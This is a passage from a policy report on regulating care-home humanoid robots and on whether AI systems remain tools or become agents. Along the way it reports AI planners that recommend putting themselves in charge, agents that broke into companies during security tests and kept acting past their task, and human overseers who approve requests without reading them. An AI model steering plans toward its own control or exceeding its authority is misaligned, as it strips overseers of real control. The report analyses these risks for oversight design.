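The robot must be able to keep a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years and a record of its safety decisions for one year. Both exist only to show the authorities that the machine complies. Neither clearly includes the robot's notes or its ordinary tool calls, so the record of the kettle might not be kept. A scalded resident's lawyer would have to ask a court to order disclosure under the Product Liability Directive.

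### China's proposed ethics standard

China has gone further than the EU in writing rules specifically for humanoids. On 2 December 2026 its industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard, aimed at robots in home care, elderly care, childcare and public services. Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, sets out the main requirements:

- The robot must identify itself as a robot for as long as it is on.
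- A user must agree before any intimate physical contact.
- One touch must turn off the robot's emotional mode, and the robot must not encourage emotional dependence.
- Each robot must carry a tamper-proof identifier, so that investigators can trace an ethics incident to whoever is responsible.
- In private settings the robot needs informed consent and automatic safeguards. It must delete stored data within set time limits, and its data must be permanently erased when someone scraps it.

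The proposal combines tool governance with agent governance. It covers product features, such as a switch that an inspector can test in a minute, and conduct, such as asking before touching someone. The standard would give duties to operators as well as to developers and makers.

Many details remain to be settled for tasks such as bathing. Washing an undressed resident presumably counts as intimate contact, so a home would need to know who can agree on behalf of someone with dementia, and whether one agreement covers every bath. It would also need to know who may use the emotional switch, because a daughter might want the robot to stop being charming to her mother against her mother's wishes.

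In June the Chinese company UBTech launched a line of lifelike humanoids with a model that recognises more than 20 emotions. China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reports more than 13,361 pre-orders, over ten times the company's sales of full-size humanoids in the whole of 2025. Two industry bodies issued an initiative on companion robots within days. UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the ethics standard. They know the machines well, but they would benefit commercially from a weak definition of "dependence".

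The ethics standard is one of nine that the ministry plans to make mandatory. The other eight cover matters such as electrical and mechanical safety, chargers, cryptography, sensitive personal data and data recording. The ministry will have to reconcile the data recording requirements with the deletion rule. The public can comment from 3 to 9 December, which is very little time for a subject this difficult.

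Another agency, China's National Data Administration, said in September that it would develop standards for robot training data, ten days after seven companies had asked for them. Stan (2026) also reports, in *China's data regulator plans standards for embodied AI*, that China has more than 70 sites for collecting this data, about 86% of them aimed at manufacturing. A standard could make the data more consistent, but it wouldn't add many examples of care work, such as steadying a nervous person getting into a bath.

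### The United States and Singapore

In July 2026 the US government banned humanoid robots made abroad (AFP, *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad*, 2026). The ban concerns supply and security. It applies to foreign-made robots regardless of how safe they are and does not cover dangerous robots made in the US.

General laws that predate humanoid robots govern their safety. Employers must protect their workers from recognised hazards. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can act against dangerous household products, and the FDA regulates any robot that counts as a medical device. Nursing homes that take federal money must keep residents' surroundings as free of accident hazards as possible and supervise residents adequately, whether a person or a robot is bathing them.

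Some in the industry want to keep it that way. Le Fil Robotique reports that Peggy Johnson, head of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, urged American policymakers to favour voluntary standards over binding regulation. Voluntary standards can be adopted faster than Congress can pass laws, but they would also be less burdensome for Agility.

For software agents, Senator Mark Warner has introduced the AI AGENT Act. According to *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* in The Regulatory Review, the bill would require consumer agents to work under documented, limited and revocable authorisation from their users, and to keep records of what they do. These requirements are nearly pure agent governance. The bill would also have a federal agency identify technical standards for how agents prove their identity to online platforms.

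Singapore published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on 22 January 2026. The voluntary framework advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data before deploying it, decide when a person must approve its actions, and test and monitor it. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) found no other formal framework devoted to agentic AI at the time.

### What each kind of rule leaves out

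The EU's machinery rules were not designed for a machine that picks its own methods. They define foreseeable misuse as the result of "readily predictable human behaviour", such as standing on a washing machine to reach a shelf. If a robot chooses to warm a bath by boiling a kettle, no human has misused anything. A broader rule, that errors in the control system must not lead to hazardous situations, probably covers this case, but nothing in it would prompt the maker to consider such cases.

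The rules for new tools have a similar weakness. The maker must ensure that connecting another device doesn't create a hazard. This requirement is reasonable for a charger or a diagnostic laptop, but hard to meet when a robot can start using new devices by itself.

The regulation requires manufacturers to prevent dangerous settings that a robot creates for itself, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for reading what the robot has written about the residents. The robot's memory needs that supervision, because a note such as "Prefers things done quickly" isn't clearly a setting and the requirement may not cover it.

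The rules for software agents are written mainly for digital actions. The typical actions in Singapore's definition are "searching the web or creating files". Raji and Bashir excluded 552 of about 995 papers from their review because the papers studied physical autonomous devices, which they said are governed differently from software. The exclusion makes sense for a literature review, but it means that neither the literature on physical devices nor the literature on software properly covers a robot that runs on a software agent.

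Revoking an agent's authority can be riskier when the agent has a body. If a user revokes a shopping agent's authority, the worst result is usually an unfinished purchase. If a care home revokes a robot's authority while it is lifting someone out of the bath, the robot still has to put that person down. An agent rule that accounted for robots would specify which actions a robot must finish before its authority ends.

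### Is existing law enough?

Herbosch, who favours targeted changes to liability law, warns against "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that AI disrupts the law in a way nothing else has. The Machinery Regulation offers some support for his warning, because its broadest requirements apply to language models without mentioning them. Broad rules also remain useful as technology changes. A 2023 law that listed the dangers of robots in detail would probably have missed robots that keep written records of their experiences.

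Desai and Riedl expect much of the necessary control to come from software design. They suggest that an agent explain its plan before it acts, so that the user can catch mistakes early. The EU already requires something similar for self-evolving machines, where relevant.

Other scholars think the gaps are real. The Regulatory Review summarises three of their arguments, each of which fits the care home:

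- Christoph Busch points out that consumer law relies on buyers reading product information. When the robot reorders the soap, nobody reads the label.
- Christina Lee calls developers "shadow principals", because they influence an agent from behind the scenes and agency law has no category for them. The developer that steers a care robot towards sponsored bath oil would be one.
- Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties directly on AI agents in high-stakes settings, without necessarily making them legal persons. A robot built to follow the law would refuse to run an illegally hot bath even if the home told it to.

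Perlo and colleagues argue more broadly that current robot rules do not suit robots that are highly autonomous or learn continuously, because both traits undermine the usual methods of safety testing. They wrote before the 2026 amendments, which resolved the overlap between the two European laws but left this problem to requirements that the Commission has yet to write.

Existing law is strongest on compensation and hardware. A scalded resident in Dublin has someone to sue, and the Irish firm can't lawfully sell a robot with an unsafe arm. The law is weakest on what happens between the sale and the accident, partly because the EU recently chose, in the Omnibus, to remove machinery from a rule that would have made operators of high-risk AI appoint a competent overseer.

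The Commission can't easily restore that duty through the Machinery Regulation, because the part it has to amend concerns design and construction. National governments can restore it, because the regulation lets them set rules to protect people while a machine is in use, as long as those rules don't require changes to the machine that conflict with the regulation. Ireland, for example, could require a trained member of staff to supervise any robot that bathes a resident, and limit how many robots that person may supervise at once.

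## Does the distinction hold as autonomy grows?

If Ireland required a trained person to supervise every bath given by a robot, the rule would work only while that person still made decisions. A robot that rarely needs help may leave its supervisor pressing "yes" all night, and the robot is then a tool in name only. Some writers expect this to happen to every useful tool. Others think that engineers can prevent it by design, or that it depends on how each owner sets up the machine. Another group would write rules for degrees of autonomy instead of separating tools from agents. Some would call every machine a tool, whatever it can do, so that companies can't blame it.

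### Why agents might replace tools

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will beat tools both in the market and in intelligence. The market argument has four premises:

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| People want results, not advice. A driver wants to arrive, not to own good directions | This is true of laundry, but many residents will want a say in how someone washes them |
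| A person who has to approve things slows the system down | The delay depends on how often the system has to ask |
| As the system improves, the person eventually does more harm than good | The person may know things that the system can't observe |
| Firms that remove the person will beat firms that don't | Laws and the fear of rare disasters can stop them. Gwern expects these to slow the change, but thinks the pressure will remain |

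Gwern supports the claim about speed with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a person accounts for a share p of the time a job takes, removing that person speeds the job up by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − p). Gwern gives the example of a trading program in which a human accounts for half the delay in each decision. Removing the human could double the program's speed, an advantage no trading firm can ignore.

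By the same formula, if the robot needs five minutes of its own time to give a bath and a nurse spends 25 minutes approving its 300 decisions one by one, removing her makes the job six times faster. Over twenty baths, she would spend eight hours and 20 minutes approving decisions, a whole shift. If she instead spends one minute checking the plan for each bath, removing her makes the job only 1.2 times faster, and all twenty baths take 20 minutes of her day. So the economic argument for removing her is strong if she approves every step and weak if she only checks the plan.

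Chess is Gwern's best evidence that people can end up getting in the way. In "advanced chess", where each player uses a program, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. But a chess program can see the whole board, while a bathing robot may not be able to tell that a resident is dizzy this morning, something the nurse who helped her out of bed knows.

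Gwern's argument about intelligence is less familiar. It goes roughly like this:

1. A system learns and reasons better when it can choose what to look at, how long to work on a problem and which data to ask for. Few researchers would dispute this.
2. Those choices are actions, so a system that makes them is more of an agent. This stretches the word. Choosing which part of a picture to examine is not like turning on a hot tap, and a system can do the one all day while leaving the other to a nurse.
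3. An agent can imitate a tool by doing nothing except answering, so the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. Gwern adds a condition, which is that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The comparison is also between the best possible systems, whereas a care home buys one that somebody could afford to build and test.

The argument is strongest for robots. Gwern imagines a huge collection of random arm movements, hardly any of which end in a successful grip. A system that could only study the collection would have almost nothing to learn from, but an agent can try its best idea, see what went wrong and try a better one. Recordings of people steering robots, like those behind RT-2, solve only part of the problem. Skilled people avoid the worst mistakes, so the recordings don't show how to recover from them.

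However, a robot can learn by trial and error in a laboratory and then work in a care home where a nurse approves its plans. Gwern makes a good case that robots need to act while they learn, but it doesn't follow that they need to act without permission afterwards.

#### The plan that removes the planner's limits

The researcher Stuart Armstrong made a shorter argument in *Tools want to become agents*. Despite the title, the argument requires only a program that searches for good plans, not one that has desires. Suppose a manager asks such a program for the best way to run twenty baths before breakfast.

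The program looks for the plan that makes the best use of the home's resources. Those resources include the program itself, which may be quicker and cleverer than anything else in the building, so the best plan is often to put the program in charge. The plan might do this implicitly, by getting the staff to consult the program constantly and always do what it recommends.

The starting premise depends on what the manager counts as "best". If she counts only time and money, a good planner will drop the nurses' approvals, because they add to both. The planner can't drop them if every acceptable plan must include an approval before anyone gets into the water. The premise about resources is false for many existing tools. Google Maps, for example, can't drive and doesn't list itself among the available vehicles.

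A commenter objected that a tool told to do a limited job and then stop will stop. The reply was that, before stopping, the tool could still suggest a plan that would turn it into an agent. That is correct, but it leaves open how often real planners would suggest such a plan. The argument clearly works in a toy example, and one participant admitted that extending it to the real world was a much longer project.

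Another commenter asked how to keep people from making a tool more of an agent when each small step seems like a good idea. This is a better description of what has happened. Claude Code's users gave up approvals without any program persuading them to. Full automatic approval was about twice as common among experienced users as among new ones, presumably because the experienced users found the requests tedious.

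### Karnofsky's prediction

When Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents in 2012, he also made a prediction, claiming that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of how human-level AI would work (*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*). His main reason was that practically all software could already run as a tool, even as it became better than people at one task after another.

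He was right for about a decade. The first widely used chatbots answered questions and left the rest to their users. A comment in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a forum discussion held 11 years later, credits him with more or less foreseeing the boom in generative AI. The commenter also thought Gwern was winning in the end, because people were turning these models into agents as fast as they could.

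Events since then support Gwern's view. RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* (2026) describes updates to Claude Code in late 2025 that let it finish complex programming tasks with far less supervision. The podcaster Rob Wiblin describes a real café and shop in which AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Karnofsky's default now holds mainly for robots, most of which still follow a fixed program or a remote operator, largely because they can't yet be trusted with more autonomy.

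He also misjudged who would build agents. He considered the argument that people would build them to win a race for power, and replied that such programmers would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of shortsighted greed, and that security measures should be used to stop them. In practice, respectable companies sell agents openly, and customers loosen the controls for convenience.

Karnofsky's technical claim has held up better. Programmers can still separate working out the best action from carrying it out, which is why the same coding agent can run with or without approvals.

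The agents that were built are also unlike the ones that worried people in 2012. Participants in the 2023 discussion recalled a thought experiment in which an AI told to fill a cauldron floods the room to be sure that it is full. One participant said that language models usually understand what such a request means, and expected a robot running on one to fill the cauldron and stop. That seems about right for a robot asked to fill a bath, which is more likely to understand the request but choose a bad way to carry it out, such as using a kettle. Still, the models that broke into real companies during security tests show that an agent with good language skills can continue a task long after it should have stopped.

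### Keeping the tool by design

Companies have built agents, but they may not have had to. Several researchers have proposed designs that would keep powerful AI as a tool. Robots are a hard test for these designs because people buy robots for their ability to act.

#### Many limited services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects to picturing advanced AI as a rational mind pursuing goals. His alternative is "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited job and together can do whatever a general intelligence could. Gwern notes that Drexler makes the opposite economic forecast, in which narrow tools outcompete agents despite the advantages of agency.

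That forecast requires specialised systems to do their jobs at least as well as a general one. General-purpose models have since overtaken specialists on several robot tests, though not on pouring. The forecast also requires the collection of specialised systems to work without an agent in charge. A robot could have separate services for grasping, balance and reading thermometers, but something must decide which to call next. The robot is a tool if a nurse decides, but if a model decides and carries on by itself, the whole robot is an agent, even though each of its parts is limited.

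#### A predictor with nothing to gain

Some defenders of tool AI argue that most of a language model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that its agency is a thin layer added later. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, agree that a model trained only to predict text has no goals. But developers usually add goals by training the model on people's ratings. Even without that training, the model can serve as an agent if someone writes a goal into its instructions and carries out whatever it produces. A thin layer of agency is enough for a simple physical task such as boiling a kettle. Developers also put much more effort into the later training now than they did in 2023.

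Bengio and his co-authors propose building AI without goals. They break agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system), and treat each as a matter of degree. Their design, Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence but can only estimate how likely a statement is to be true. One part generates explanations for the data, and another averages over them to answer a question. The system starts afresh with each question, so it can't develop a plan across them. Bengio calls the intended system "memoryless and state-less" in *Introducing LawZero*.

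A sceptic will ask how anyone could know that such a system has no hidden goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, offer a mathematical answer. Their system learns to distinguish "someone wrote that X is true" from "X is true", so that it explains what people say instead of imitating them. Its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. To cause the kind of harm they consider, it would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way, usually across many questions, and they argue that very few possible predictors would do so by accident. Their bound is

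chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up among all predictors with similar training error, before training favours any of them. C is the most that training could multiply that share by. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Those figures are invented, and the argument is only as good as the reasons for thinking that R and C are small. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, describes the result in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says that the team has proposed experiments to test them.

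A predictor can't run a bath, but it could check a robot that does. In the 2026 design, a guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system goes ahead with the odds if it holds back, and blocks the action when the increase is too large. This comparison would suit robots, for which doing nothing can be dangerous:

| Situation | Chance of injury if the robot goes ahead | Chance if it holds back | Effect on the odds of injury |
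|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering a resident who is halfway out of the bath | 1% | 5% | Fall by about four-fifths, so the guardrail allows it |
| Pouring a boiling kettle into an occupied bath | 50% | 0.1% | Rise about a thousandfold, so the guardrail blocks it |

The percentages are again made up, and a real predictor would have to get them roughly right. The safety case does not cover mistakes caused by missing data, such as not knowing that a resident has numb feet. The home could include her notes in each question, but only carefully, because the 2025 paper warns that feeding the system its own outputs and new observations is how one would turn it into an agent. That paper also says the guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards, which could make it expensive.

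The bigger difficulty is demand for agents. Bengio told Wiblin in April 2026 that the world wants them, and that the next step in his research is an agentic Scientist AI. This system would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose what to do based on those estimates. If it then acted without a person's approval, it would be an agent, perhaps a much safer one. The 2026 paper does not cover the safety of agents built on the predictor. So the most developed proposal for non-agentic AI is already moving towards agency, much as Gwern would have expected.

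#### Autonomy with guarantees

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, accepts some autonomy in AI systems. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he thinks the danger lies in systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable all at once. An auction-bidding program is autonomous but narrow, so he counts it among the least problematic kinds of AI. In his view, systems that combine two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and would take major efforts to manage. He returned to the subject in a May 2026 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*.

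Aguirre uses "tool" to mean a system that people can reliably control, which includes some systems classed as agents in this report. People should make the key decisions. When the system acts alone, its maker should guarantee the limits of what it can do, which means giving a probability that those limits will hold and a reason to believe it.

A care-home robot is general and fairly autonomous but clumsier than a person, so it would probably need a lot of managing. A mechanical valve could meet Aguirre's standard because engineers can test thousands of identical ones, but the model that plans the bath can't meet it yet. Showing that the model's serious mistakes are rare enough could take millions of test movements.

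Aguirre hopes that mathematical proofs will eventually supply such guarantees, for example that a person can always shut a system down. For a humanoid, a proof about the software would not be enough, because someone leaning on the robot's arm could fall when it stops.

### Arrangements, degrees and labels

The definitions of tool and agent used here already favour the view that the distinction depends on how a model is deployed. On this view, the same model is a tool if its actions need approval and an agent if they don't.

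One objection to calling a system a tool because a person approves its actions is that people can approve an action without really deciding on it. Another, from Yudkowsky, is that the model influences the decision by selecting what to tell the person. Changing a setting can change whether a system is labelled a tool or an agent, but a model that describes its plans misleadingly is dangerous on either setting.

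Under the deployment view, if a household can switch off approvals in a menu, the maker has in effect sold an agent and should test the robot with approvals off. A maker who wants to sell only a tool would have to make the approval step hard to remove.

People who think agency is a matter of degree would replace the labels "tool" and "agent" with a profile that rates each component of agency. They are right that these components vary, often separately, but it is less clear that rules should depend on the whole profile. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four scales, each running from 0 to 5, allow 1,296 combinations, and no legislature will write a rule for each. Makers would also dispute every score near a threshold.

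Each rule can depend on a single property. The chance of irreversible harm could determine which steps need approval, and the degree of autonomy could determine how closely someone must watch the system. A cut-off can also be useful where there is no sharp boundary. British vehicle-lighting rules, for example, define the hours of darkness as starting half an hour after sunset, even though dusk is gradual.

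The case for always saying "tool" is based on Rehak's reasonable fear that companies will avoid responsibility by blaming their "agents". But the Air Canada ruling and California's AB 316 limit that defence, and neither depends on a theory of agency.

Calling everything a tool can let companies avoid responsibility too. If a robot is only a tool, its maker can say the nurse who used it made the decision. A care home can say it bought an approved product and had no further duty to watch it. The EU's recent changes to the AI Act had a similar effect by dropping the duty to appoint a competent overseer for high-risk AI in machinery.

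Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, cautions that even if AI systems are tools, people need to be careful not to become dependent on them and on the logic built into them. A nurse who has relied on an AI planner for two years may no longer notice a bad plan, whether the planner is classed as a tool or an agent.

### Three robots

The five views are easier to judge on particular machines.

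| View | Only proposes movements | Operator approves everything unread | Full authority in one room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents will replace tools | A tool for now | Already an agent | An agent that will soon get more rooms |
| Design can preserve tools | The intended result | A failure of the design | Acceptable to Aguirre if the limits are guaranteed |
| It depends on the deployment | Tool | Agent in practice | Agent |
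| It is a matter of degree | Low autonomy | High autonomy, whatever the screen shows | High autonomy, limited reach |
| Always say "tool" | Tool | Tool | Tool |

#### The robot that only proposes

*Tools versus agents* gives an extreme example of a tool that, when asked to prevent human suffering, offers a choice of two plans, either to kill everybody or to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. A person can easily reject the first. Similarly, a nurse who wants to warm a cooling bath could choose between "add two boiling kettles" and "help her out, then run the hot tap".

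The nurse can do this because the options are in words, not gripper positions. A maker that wants her to share responsibility therefore has to give her proposals she can understand, with the risks included.

This arrangement also has a physical limit, because a legged robot needs dozens of balance commands a second and nobody can approve those. Every walking humanoid therefore balances without approval, even if it asks before each larger movement. The maker has to answer for the robot's balance, even when the nurse can answer for the choice of plan.

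#### The robot whose operator reads nothing

On paper, this robot looks like the first one. It has the same approval button, and the log shows that a person authorised every movement.

The collapse argument is most convincing here, because the nurse has stopped deciding even though nobody removed her from the process. To measure how far this has gone, the home could occasionally insert harmless but obviously wrong requests, such as filling the bath with the plug out, and count how many the nurse refuses. Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer than one in seven clearly dangerous commands. If the nurse does no better, the home should treat the robot as unsupervised and restrict it accordingly.

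The "tool" label gives its worst result in this case because it implies that the nurse decided, so the blame for a scald falls on the person with the least power over the arrangement. If the home gave her twenty robots and one second per request, the home decided that nobody would read the requests. A better rule would count an approval only if the person had time to understand the request and could refuse it without being punished for the delay. A nurse who had a minute and didn't read the request would still share the blame.

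#### The robot with a room of its own

Suppose a robot runs the laundry at night behind a locked door. It decides what to wash, at what temperature and in what order, without anyone's approval. It is plainly an agent, yet it may also be the safest of the three, because it can ruin clothes but can't drop a resident.

Product rules are useful for the boundary. An inspector can test the lock and check that the robot stops safely when someone opens the door. Inside, the home needs only light supervision, such as a log and a weekly look at the results.

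But a robot confined to one room can still affect things outside it. If the laundry shares a boiler with the bathrooms and the robot can raise the water temperature to get the sheets cleaner, it can scald someone upstairs. If it can order detergent, it can also spend money. The restriction has to cover pipes, accounts and network connections as well as walls.

The choice of room matters even more. A robot working in a bathroom with a resident inside would need far stricter supervision than the laundry robot, even with the same autonomy and floor area, because the walls protect everyone except the resident, who is most at risk.

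### Facts about machines and decisions about duties

Some of these disagreements are about what systems are like, and evidence can settle them. Researchers can measure how much time approvals take and how many bad requests a tired nurse catches. They can also test whether a robot can learn without trial and error, and perhaps one day whether a predictor has hidden goals. Gwern, Armstrong, Drexler and Bengio mostly make claims of this kind. The claim that agency comes in degrees is another.

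The demand to keep the word "tool" is instead a proposal about who should pay for harm and who should supervise the system, so no experiment on a robot could refute it. Someone could accept all of Gwern's forecasts and still hold the maker liable for any injury the robot causes.

The deployment view mixes a question of fact with a question of responsibility. The robot does act without approval at three in the morning, but legislators and courts decide whether the home or the maker that put the setting in the menu should answer for it. They can divide responsibility according to who could have prevented the harm, and change the division when the evidence changes.

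If Gwern is right that homes will keep finding reasons to remove approvals, a law that attaches duties only to the person who approves will leave fewer and fewer people with any duty. The home's duty should therefore grow when it removes the nurse's decision, because nobody else can then stop the bath.
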